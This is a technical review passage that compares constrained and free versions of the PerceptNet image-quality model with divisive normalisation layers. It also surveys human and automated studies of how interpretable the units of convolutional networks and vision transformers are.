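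The number of parameters in a Gabor filter doesn't depend on its size. A filter 31 pixels wide has 961 weights for each input channel, but five parameters set its shape: two widths and an orientation for the envelope that fades the stripes, and a frequency and an orientation for the stripes.

| Layer | Intended role | What training can adjust | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Division | compress high luminances | one constant and one weight, shared by red, green and blue | 2 |
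| 2. Colour mixing | form opponent channels | a 3 × 3 matrix | 9 |
| 3. Division | adapt to coloured light | a constant and a weight per channel | 6 |
| 4. Centre-surround filters | set contrast sensitivity | two shape numbers and a strength for each of nine filters | 27 |
| 5. Division | normalise local contrast, as in the LGN | a constant, a pool width and a pool strength per channel | 9 |
| 6. Gabor filters | detect orientation and frequency, as in V1 | filter shapes, and how strongly each filter draws on each input | 456 |
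| 7. Division | normalise across V1 channels | constants, pool widths and pool strengths | 425 |
| 8. Output scaling | set the importance of each channel | one factor per channel | 128 |

The sixth layer has 128 filters. Half of them analyse brightness, at four frequencies, eight orientations and two phases. Each colour channel has 32, at two frequencies. Because the network knows the frequency $f$ and orientation $\theta$ of every filter, the last DN layer can generate its pool weights from them:

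$$G_{ij}(d) \;\propto\; \exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d^2}{\sigma_s^2} + \frac{(f_i-f_j)^2}{\sigma_f^2} + \frac{(\theta_i-\theta_j)^2}{\sigma_\theta^2}\right)\right]$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two positions in the image, and the three widths determine how quickly suppression fades with distance, frequency and orientation. If $\sigma_\theta$ is 30 degrees, a channel tuned 22.5 degrees away has 75% of the weight of one with the same orientation, and a channel at right angles has 1%. Each channel also has a strength, and a 3 × 3 matrix controls suppression between brightness and the two colours.

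For comparison, the group trained a free version with filters and pools of the same size. Its parameter counts imply that the last DN layer sums over 21 × 21 positions in all 128 channels, which requires 7,225,344 pool weights, or 95% of the network's parameters. The constrained version generates all of these weights from 297 numbers. The free version is therefore far larger than the original PerceptNet, whose GDN layers normalise only across the channels at one position.

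Vision science leads us to expect the largest weights between similar channels. Parametric PerceptNet's constrained layer has this pattern built in, so only the widths it learns can be a finding. Burg and colleagues left the pool weights free in their V1 model, so the same pattern there was a finding about neurons.

### Three versions and a human ceiling

The group compared the free version with two constrained ones, training all three on TID2008. Both constrained versions started from values chosen to match human vision, such as a standard matrix for the opponent colours. Training could then adjust all 1,062 parameters in the fully trained version, but only the 128 output factors in the hand-set version, whose first seven layers kept their starting values. The table gives the size of the three versions' correlations with people's ratings.

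| Version | Trained parameters | TID2008 (training) | TID2013 (validation) | KADID10K (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 7,598,852 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Constrained, fully trained | 1,062 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Constrained, hand-set | 128 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Estimated human ceiling | | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

KADID10K is the fairest test, because TID2013 uses the same original photographs as TID2008. The free version's score dropped the most between training and test, as expected with about 4,500 parameters for each of the 1,700 rated pictures in TID2008. The hand-set version did worst in every column but still beat SSIM, which scored 0.66 on the test data.

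To estimate the human ceiling, Vila-Tomás and colleagues drew a random rating for each picture from a normal distribution with the published average and spread, then correlated these ratings with the averages. They call the mean result the maximum attainable correlation. However, the models predict the averages, so a perfect prediction would score 1. If the published spread describes individual people, the ceiling roughly measures how well one person's ratings match the group's. The fully trained version exceeds this ceiling even on the test data, so the ceiling is a useful reference point but not a limit.

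The group also trained 23 mixed versions, each with some layers constrained and others free. All 25 networks scored between 0.887 and 0.908 on the validation data. One with free centre-surround filters but constrained Gabor and last DN layers scored 0.906 with only 5,233 parameters, while the free version scored 0.899. Predicting these ratings therefore does not require millions of separate pool weights.

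Vila-Tomás and colleagues conclude from this comparison that Gabor filters are a good constraint, because every network that beat the free version used them. This holds only on the training data, since the best network on the validation data had free filters in that layer. Two runs of the fully constrained network differed by 0.008 on the validation data, so most of the differences between the 25 networks are too small to interpret.

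### Reading the layers in order

The group passed one picture, darkened towards one side, through all three versions and plotted each layer's responses along with its filters or response curves.

In the constrained versions, the first layer treats red, green and blue identically, so it can only change brightness, which it does by brightening dark regions and compressing light ones. The free version learned a different curve for each colour and visibly altered the picture's colours. Vila-Tomás and colleagues suspect that distortions in the database favour a particular colour direction. Part of the free version's colour analysis therefore takes place before the colour layer, which a reader who trusted the first layer's name would miss.

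In the colour layer, the hand-set version separates brightness, red-green and yellow-blue. The fully trained version started with the same matrix but ended with two brightness channels and one colour channel. The group attributes this to brightness mattering much more than colour for judging the distortions in TID2008. Surprisingly, the free version stayed closer to human vision in this layer, with two of its three rows resembling the standard opponent matrix.

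The fully trained version loses colour information, which is more serious than a change of labels. Vila-Tomás and colleagues report that the first and last rows of its matrix became equal. When a 3 × 3 matrix has two equal rows, the corrected red, green and blue values can change in at least one direction without changing any of the three outputs. No later layer can recover this information, so the network would not respond to certain colour changes that people may see easily. The method of Berardino and colleagues would immediately identify such a change as the distortion the model predicts to be least visible.

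**Colour adaptation.** The group had set the third layer by hand to compress brightness and leave the two colour channels almost unchanged. In the fully trained version, the one remaining colour channel became much more nonlinear than the two brightness channels.

The hand-set centre-surround filters pass medium frequencies best in brightness and lower frequencies best in colour, following human contrast sensitivity. The fully trained version's filters still enhance edges, because their formula allows little else, but the filters of the first and last channels swapped places. Both channels now carry brightness, so the swap makes practically no difference. The free version's filters have no visible structure, and its responses mix up spatial information so much that the picture begins to disappear.

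**Gabor filters.** Many of the free version's responses are repeated, and they show no clear tuning to frequency or orientation. Its filters also cover a smaller range of frequencies than the constrained ones. In the fully trained version, filters that originally received only brightness or only one colour learned to combine these inputs, because the change in the second layer meant that the channels no longer carried the signals the filters were set up to receive.

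A unit with a Gabor filter deep in the network may not respond to Gabor patterns in the picture, because five other layers process the picture first. The group therefore searched for the picture that most strongly activated the central unit of each channel. In the constrained versions, these pictures were Gabor-like and matched the filter's frequency, orientation and colour.

In the final normalisation of the hand-set version, channels with similar frequencies and orientations suppress each other most. In the fully trained version, the orientation curve became flat for some channels, so those channels weight all orientations equally. This equal weighting is close to Heeger's original account of V1 and unlike the tuned pool that Burg and colleagues found in neurons. It is poor evidence against tuning in the brain, because people's ratings of these pictures may not depend on such tuning.

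Vila-Tomás and colleagues did not make this plot for the free version, whose channels have no stated frequency or orientation. The constraint helps a reader most here, because they can use one width to answer a question about orientation that would otherwise require measuring the tuning of 128 filters and sorting millions of pool weights.

In the fully trained version, many of the 128 output factors became zero and a few became very large. The group thinks this selects the frequencies and orientations useful for predicting the ratings. If so, the pool weights of a channel with a zero factor affect the output only through that channel's suppression of the others.

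### Feature spreading

Here, colour analysis moved out of its intended layer, resulting in feature spreading. The ratings depend only on the network's final responses, so any way of dividing the computations among layers is equally good if it gives the same distances.

Two DN layers in a row show how this can happen to a nonlinearity. Suppose each has one unit, a weight of 1 and its own constant, so that the first computes $y = x/(\beta_1 + x)$ and the second computes $z = y/(\beta_2 + y)$. Substituting one into the other gives

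$$z = \frac{1}{1+\beta_2}\cdot\frac{x}{h + x}, \qquad h = \frac{\beta_1\beta_2}{1+\beta_2}$$

The shape of the final curve depends only on $h$, and many pairs of constants give the same $h$. Both networks in the table have $h = 0.5$.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Constants $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ | 0.55, 10 | 5, 0.111 |
| First layer's responses to drives of 0.5 and 1 | 0.476, 0.645 | 0.091, 0.167 |
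| Increase in the first layer when the drive doubles | 35% | 83% |
| Final responses to drives of 0.5 and 1 | 0.045, 0.061 | 0.45, 0.60 |
| Increase in the final response when the drive doubles | 33% | 33% |

In network A, the first layer does nearly all the compression, while in network B the first layer is close to linear and the second does most of the compression. The final responses differ only by a constant factor of 9.9, which does not affect a correlation, so ratings could never be used to distinguish the two networks. Yet someone interpreting the first layer would describe network A as strongly compressive and network B as almost linear.

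PerceptNet has filters between its DN layers, so the exchange is seldom this exact, but there are many more parameters to exchange. A large output from one layer also makes the next layer's constant small relative to its input, which strengthens that layer's normalisation. A reader therefore cannot judge how nonlinear a layer is from its constant alone.

The constrained formulas remove only some of this freedom. In the last DN layer, each channel has a strength in the pool and an output factor. If we double a Gabor filter's output, divide its pool strength by 4 and halve its output factor, the three changes cancel, much as they do when we rescale a GDN layer. The widths $\sigma_s$, $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_\theta$ do not change, so they are safer to interpret than the strengths.

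### What happens when layers keep their hand-set values

To find out how far the hand-set values were from a good solution, the group trained the constrained network several more times, fixing more layers each time.

| Layers kept at hand-set values | Trained parameters | TID2008 | TID2013 | KADID10K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,062 | 0.926 | 0.882 | 0.797 |
| 1 | 1,060 | 0.922 | 0.877 | 0.767 |
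| 1–2 | 1,051 | 0.910 | 0.881 | 0.789 |
| 1–3 | 1,045 | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.776 |
| 1–4 | 1,018 | 0.886 | 0.855 | 0.745 |
| 1–5 | 1,009 | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.729 |
| 1–6 | 553 | 0.847 | 0.818 | 0.708 |
| 1–7 | 128 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 0.713 |
| all | 0 | 0.417 | 0.463 | 0.527 |

Agreement with the training ratings fell as more layers kept their biological values. The group sees this as a trade-off for keeping the network understandable. They also stress that the network with only 128 trained factors comes close to the human ceiling, and they take this as a sign that their hand-set values are near a good solution.

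The last row weakens that argument. With every value set by hand, the correlation on TID2008 was 0.417, well below the 0.653 that SSIM achieved with no training on these ratings. Training only the output factors doubled the model's correlation. The biological layers may supply useful responses, but the model's agreement with people depends heavily on the one trained layer.

The experiment also shows that the ratings barely constrain the last DN layer. Training its 425 constants and pool parameters raised the correlation on TID2008 by only 0.018 and slightly lowered it on KADID10K. Training the six numbers in the colour adaptation layer raised it by 0.024 on TID2008 and 0.013 on KADID10K. When a layer hardly affects the training score, its parameters can take many different values, so interpreting the trained values biologically is risky even when the parameters have clear names.

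### How readable the constrained network is

Vila-Tomás and colleagues describe the hand-set version as fully interpretable, and it is in the sense that each of its first seven layers has a documented purpose and does what its designers intended. But they chose those layers' values from the vision literature before training, so reading the values back shows what the group put into the network, not what the network learned from the ratings. Vila-Tomás, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Turing Test for Artificial Nets devoted to model Human Vision*, concede this for an older hand-built model, whose receptive fields resemble human ones "obviously because they were parametrically imposed".

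The trained part is harder to interpret. In the hand-set version, layer 4 applies the human contrast sensitivity function, but the trained output factors come later and can strengthen or weaken any frequency again. For instance, if layer 4 passes a fine pattern at a quarter of its strength, an output factor four times as large can restore the pattern's effect on the final distance (ignoring the divisions in between). A correct description of layer 4 alone could therefore lead to a wrong conclusion about the whole network. This means feature spreading is possible even in the version with seven fixed layers.

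A flatter contrast sensitivity curve than the one the designers imposed might even fit the ratings better. The contrast sensitivity function describes patterns that people can barely detect, but most distortions in a rated database are easy to see. Perceived contrast depends much less on frequency for clearly visible patterns than for faint ones. Measuring the trained network's overall sensitivity at each frequency, before and after the output factors, would show whether those factors have flattened the curve.

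The group's standard for interpretability is also open to question, because they mostly judge a layer by whether it resembles known biology. The colour layer of the fully trained version computes brightness twice and keeps one colour contrast. This is easy to describe, but it fails their standard. Calling such a layer uninterpretable confuses being unlike human vision with being hard to understand. The group partly accepts this distinction, since they say the constrained form lets them follow how a change in one layer affects the rest even when the values are not human-like.

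They also suggest that the constrained versions make it easier to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar data. This is the most useful claim for anyone who wants transparent networks, and the hardest to assess, because the group did not ask anyone to make such predictions. A direct test would give people the parameters of each version, ask them to predict its responses to new patterns, and compare their predictions with its actual responses. The masking patterns that exposed the fault in Model A would suit this test.

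The constraints did bring benefits that do not depend on how interpretability is defined. The constrained networks learned faster and more smoothly than the free one. The formulas helped even before training. With random initial values, drawn from biologically plausible ranges for the constrained networks, the constrained networks agreed better with the ratings than the free ones and varied less.

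### Too much freedom or a weak training goal

The free version's disorderly filters could have two causes. With 7.6 million parameters, the network may be too flexible for training to find readable filters, or readable filters may not help it predict the ratings. Vila-Tomás and colleagues give an explanation like the first for the free version's accuracy, suggesting that it could in principle reach the constrained solution but that its many parameters make that solution hard to find. Training on the ratings moved the colour layer and final pool of the fully trained constrained version away from their biological starting values. That version has only 1,062 parameters, so millions of free weights cannot explain the change, which suggests that the ratings also play a part.

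A researcher could test the two explanations by training a free network to copy all the final responses of the hand-set version instead of predicting ratings. If it recovered centre-surround and Gabor-like filters, the ratings would be the problem; if it failed, excess freedom would be the more likely cause. Copying is a much more demanding goal because a rating supplies one number for a pair of pictures, while the last layer supplies 128 responses at every position. For a picture of 64 × 64 pixels, which the network reduces to 16 × 16 positions, that is 32,768 numbers, each depending on the filters in a different way.

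Copying would also fix the overall scale of the responses, which a correlation leaves free. Networks A and B produce curves of the same shape, but their maximum responses are 0.09 and 0.9, so a network that had to match the exact responses could not swap one pair of constants for the other. If the two layers also had learned pool weights, however, several combinations of constants and pool weights would again give identical responses, so recovering the filters would not mean recovering all of these values.

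Such a test would be easier than any real application. Both networks would have the same sequence of layers, so a perfect solution with centre-surround and Gabor filters would exist. Nobody has a complete set of responses from a human visual system for a network to copy. Recordings such as those Burg and colleagues used are the nearest equivalent, but they cover a small sample of noisy neurons in a system whose stages may not match the network's.

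PerceptNet can also be trained without human ratings. In *From Images to Perception*, Hernández-Cámara, Malo and Laparra (2025) attached a decoder to PerceptNet and trained both to reconstruct about 200,000 photographs. Of all the layers, the V1-like one at the end of PerceptNet then agreed best with the human ratings in TID2013. Training the network to remove moderate noise or slight blur improved the agreement, but stronger noise or blur reduced it. A mild penalty on active units also improved the agreement slightly.

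Reconstructing an image is a more demanding goal than predicting its rating, because the responses must preserve enough information to rebuild every pixel. It could also discourage the loss of a colour channel, since the decoder would then get some colours wrong. But the group evaluated these networks only by their correlation with ratings and did not examine the filters or pool weights, so it remains unknown whether reconstruction keeps colour, contrast and orientation in their intended layers or distributes them differently.

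## How readable standard convolutional networks are

All three versions of PerceptNet contain divisive normalisation, so comparing them cannot show whether division makes a network easier to interpret. To find that out, we also need to know how much people can learn about an ordinary network, whose weights have no intended meaning. Researchers have measured this in experiments with thousands of participants. Most of these experiments test whether people can tell what makes a single unit respond. In a convolutional layer, a unit usually means a whole channel, with its activity averaged over the image.

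### How researchers interpret a unit

The simplest method is to run the network on a large set of photographs and look at the ones that activate the unit most. Relevance propagation explains one output for one image, whereas this method is meant to show what the unit responds to in general. The photographs can be ambiguous because features rarely occur alone. If a unit detects feathers, its top photographs will mostly show birds, and a reader can't tell whether it responds to the feathers, the beak or the sky.

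Feature visualisation is meant to avoid this by synthesising an image. A program starts from random noise, then repeatedly computes how each pixel affects the unit's activity and changes the pixels to increase that activity. *Feature Visualization* (2017) presents such images for every channel of GoogLeNet, an early image classifier also called InceptionV1.

Researchers can also trace the weights between units. *Zoom In* describes networks as features joined by weights into "circuits", often with fewer than a dozen features each. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares the weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program. A weight is informative only if the reader already knows what both units detect, so circuit research depends on the other two methods. Pool weights in a GDN layer have the same limitation.

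In one respect, though, an ordinary layer is easier to follow than a DN layer. A weight of 0.5 from a unit with an activity of 4 adds 2 to the next unit's drive regardless of the other units' activity, whereas the effect of a pool weight in a DN layer depends on that activity.

### Choosing between two photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how well people understand units after seeing example images. On one side of the screen, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, and on the other side nine that activated it least. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, one from each extreme, and the participant had to pick the one that activated the unit more. A participant who guessed would score 50% on average.

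The group tested nine networks, chosen to vary in four ways:

- **Size:** from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million.
- **Architecture:** convolutional networks of different widths and depths, and vision transformers.
- **Training data:** about one million labelled photographs, or 400 million images with captions.
- **Training scheme:** ordinary training, or training to resist adversarial examples.

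The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network and showed each unit to 30 people. In total, they collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units from more than 1,900 participants, and 76,000 of these passed their quality checks.

With photographs as the explanation, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and none reached the 10 percentage points that the group considered practically relevant. Larger networks, more data, newer architectures and different training schemes did not make units easier to interpret. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored slightly below GoogLeNet.

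Synthesised images helped less than photographs for every network tested with both. Training ResNet-50 against adversarial examples made its synthesised images significantly more useful, but photographs still worked better. The group did not test synthesised images for transformers. The only available method added strong noise at each step, which amounted to a random search for activating images, and the images became unintelligible without the noise.

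The score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. For two of the networks, the group repeated the test with photographs from the 99th and 1st percentiles of the unit's activity, and accuracy fell sharply. With synthesised images it was close to chance. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of the others do, so people had learned what the unit responds to most strongly but little about its ordinary behaviour. Units that were easy in the first test were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

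Newer methods may produce better synthesised images. *VITAL* (2025) aligns them more closely with real images. In a study with 58 participants, people's descriptions of these images were much closer to the correct class than their descriptions of images from earlier methods. The images represented classes with known names, so the result is weaker evidence about units in the middle of a network, which may detect something that has no name.

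### Scoring units without people

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore automated the task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). They replaced the participant with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity of photograph $q$ to a set of example images $E$. If $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the strongly and weakly activating photographs, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the two sets of examples, the program computes

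$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)$$

The difference $\Delta_+ - \Delta_-$ is large when each photograph resembles its own set more than the other set. A sigmoid function converts this difference into a probability of choosing correctly, and the unit's score is the average probability over 20 trials.

These scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores for individual units, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The scores also predicted new results. The group picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks, and 236 new participants found the high-scoring units much easier than the low-scoring ones.

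They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Average scores per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units (rank correlation −0.59). Much of the variation between networks came from a minority of units that were close to uninterpretable.

A ResNet-50 showed the same trade-off during training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then fell as the network became more accurate. The group suggests that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, which are easy to recognise, and later replaces them with more complex ones. A high score therefore does not mean that a network performs its task well.

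### Guessing by elimination

Both versions of the choice task are flawed because a participant who sees that one photograph resembles the weakly activating examples can pick the other without knowing what the unit detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about what it detects. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

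In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues point out that the order reverses relative to each network's own baseline, with ResNet-50 about 23 points above and ViT-B/32 about 27. But ViT-B/32 had a lower baseline and so more room to improve. Both networks gain a little under 60% of the distance from their baseline to 100%, which is practically a tie. The control experiment is better evidence that the old test cannot rank similar networks than that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable than ResNet-50.

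The automated score probably has the same weakness, because it also increases with similarity to the weakly activating examples. The differences among the 835 networks are small enough for this to affect the ranking.

### Features that do not match units

The 2023 experiment rests on the explicit assumption that each feature corresponds to a single unit. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by assigning each feature to a combination of units. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues report in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) that some of these combinations are easier to interpret than individual units.

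Researchers now usually look for such combinations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on the activity of one layer. It rewrites the layer's activity $h$ as a longer list of features $z$, most of them zero, and reconstructs the activity as $\hat h$. In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the SAE favours zeros.

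How much this helps seems to depend on the original layer. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied SAEs to a layer of GoogLeNet with an average score of 0.91, they found no clear benefit. In a ResNet-50 layer with an average of 0.85, SAE features scored up to 0.92.

Colin and colleagues used their own tests of SAE features, in which participants could not answer by ruling out a second photograph. Participants saw a synthesised image and nine strongly activating images with heatmaps showing where the feature was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The group analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people on six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learn general-purpose features from unlabelled or captioned images.

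| Network | Training | Pointing score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

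All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a network of the same size trained with labels. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement, so people's feeling that they understand a model is a poor guide to whether they do. This matters for DN research too, where researchers often judge by eye whether filters or pool weights make sense.

The group concludes that interpretability is unrelated to performance, but a study of only six networks could easily miss a relationship. Its rank correlation between pointing score and classification accuracy was −0.48, not far from the −0.59 across 835 networks. The best predictor of the pointing score was how tightly a feature's activity was confined to one part of the image (rank correlation 0.91). The 2023 experiment found no reliable link of this kind for individual units, so the pattern may hold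 only for SAE features or for averages over whole networks.

According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), features that spread across an image also cause problems for explanations based on top images. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) therefore feeds the network a blank white image, switches on one feature artificially, and has a connected language model describe the result. This tests what the feature causes, whereas top images only show what it occurs with. Other researchers still rely on top images. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), for example, measures interpretability mainly by how similar a feature's top images are.

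### Local response normalisation in InceptionV1

InceptionV1, the vision network that circuit researchers have studied most, contains a fixed form of DN. The GitHub user liv0617 (2024), in *fix parameters for LocalResponseNorm0 and LocalResponseNorm1*, listed the contents of the original network file used by Lucid, a feature visualisation library. The file has two local response normalisation layers. The second follows the third convolution and computes

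$$b_i = \frac{a_i}{\sqrt{2 + 10^{-4}\sum_{j=i-5}^{i+5} a_j^2}}$$

The pool contains the channel itself and five neighbours on each side. As in AlexNet, the pool has no learned weights to interpret. The sum under the square root doubles from 2 to 4 when one channel in the pool reaches an activity of about 141, or when all eleven reach about 43. When activities are well below those levels, the layer divides them all by about 1.4.

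A PyTorch copy of the network had the wrong constants in both normalisation layers. This made liv0617's plots of curve detectors (units that respond to curved edges) look very different from the published ones, and correcting the constants reproduced the published plots. The layers clearly affect later units, but the error does not show that the division is strongly nonlinear, because even in an almost linear layer, a wrong constant changes the size of the output relative to the fixed biases in later layers.

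It is unclear how circuit researchers accounted for this division when they traced weights. Every connection from the third convolution to the next layer of features passes through the division. If a researcher treats the divisor as constant, every connection keeps its sign, and when activity in the pool is low, the connections also keep their relative strengths. This approximation is least accurate for images that strongly activate several neighbouring channels. Circuits between later layers don't cross either normalisation layer.

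The name of one layer in that study suggests that the group used Lucid's version of GoogLeNet, which includes the two normalisation layers. But GoogLeNet differs from the other networks in many other ways, so its first place among the 835 networks is not evidence that DN makes units readable.

### The missing comparison

A literature search found no study that applies the same interpretability test to both a network with learned divisive normalisation and a matched convolutional network. None of the 835 networks in the automated study uses learned pool weights.

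The closest experiment concerns batch normalisation. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) compares the regions where a unit is active with those people have labelled as showing a concept, such as "car" or "striped". If the overlap is large enough, the unit counts as a detector for that concept, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet lowered this score significantly, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. The standard AlexNet already contains local response normalisation, so the baseline also uses division.

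The paper suggests that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to mix features across units. In a second experiment, a random rotation was applied to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new channel mixed all the old ones. This reduced the number of detected concepts by 80%. The information was still there, and after the later layers were retrained, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. So single units in AlexNet are much easier to interpret than random combinations, which is compatible with the finding that some carefully chosen combinations are easier still.

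This suggests one way in which DN could matter. Suppose a GDN layer has the same constant $\beta$ for every channel and the same value $\gamma$ for every pool weight. A rotation $Q$ leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so

$$\frac{Qx}{\sqrt{\beta + \gamma\sum_j (Qx)_j^2}} = Q\,\frac{x}{\sqrt{\beta + \gamma\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

When the pool weights are equal, rotating the layer's input rotates its output in the same way, so the layer does not favour solutions that keep each feature in its own unit. Unequal pool weights break this symmetry, as does a ReLU. Learned pool weights might therefore help keep features in separate units, but nobody seems to have tested this.

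Two other comparisons are related but measure something else. *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (2020) reports that a network whose units compete to represent each image, with about 4% active at a time, is more interpretable than a convolutional counterpart. This competition resembles normalisation, but the network does not use DN, and the evidence is mostly examples matched to categories by eye. Vila-Tomás and colleagues compared three biologically inspired models on properties of human vision. A hand-built model did best, followed by PerceptNet and then a U-Net with DN. This comparison measures how closely the models resemble human vision, not whether people can tell what their units do.

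A matched test would take little computation, because Miller and colleagues have already trained versions of AlexNet with and without learned DN, and the automated score takes an average of less than an hour per network on one graphics processor. Colin and colleagues' pointing test could then check the result with people. Network Dissection would suit PerceptNet less well, because Network Dissection's list of concepts covers objects, materials and textures rather than stripes of a particular frequency.

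The results would need careful interpretation because division changes which images activate a unit most. Suppose the response is $x/(1 + x + s)$, where $x$ is the unit's drive and $s$ is the weighted activity of its neighbours. A busy photograph with a drive of 8 and neighbour activity of 10 gives a response of 0.42, while a plain one with a drive of 5 and neighbour activity of 0 gives 0.83. Without division, the busy photograph would rank first. The top images of a DN unit may therefore show its preferred feature with little else around it, which could make the feature easier to recognise.

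Such a test would still not tell us whether people can interpret the pool weights. Top images show what excites a unit, so they would not have revealed the suppression that even the ordinary CNN fitted to V1 had learned. Researchers could test this by showing participants a unit's preferred pattern, the pool weights and the features they connect, then asking which added pattern would reduce the response most. They could ask the same question about a matched CNN, with its ordinary weights instead.
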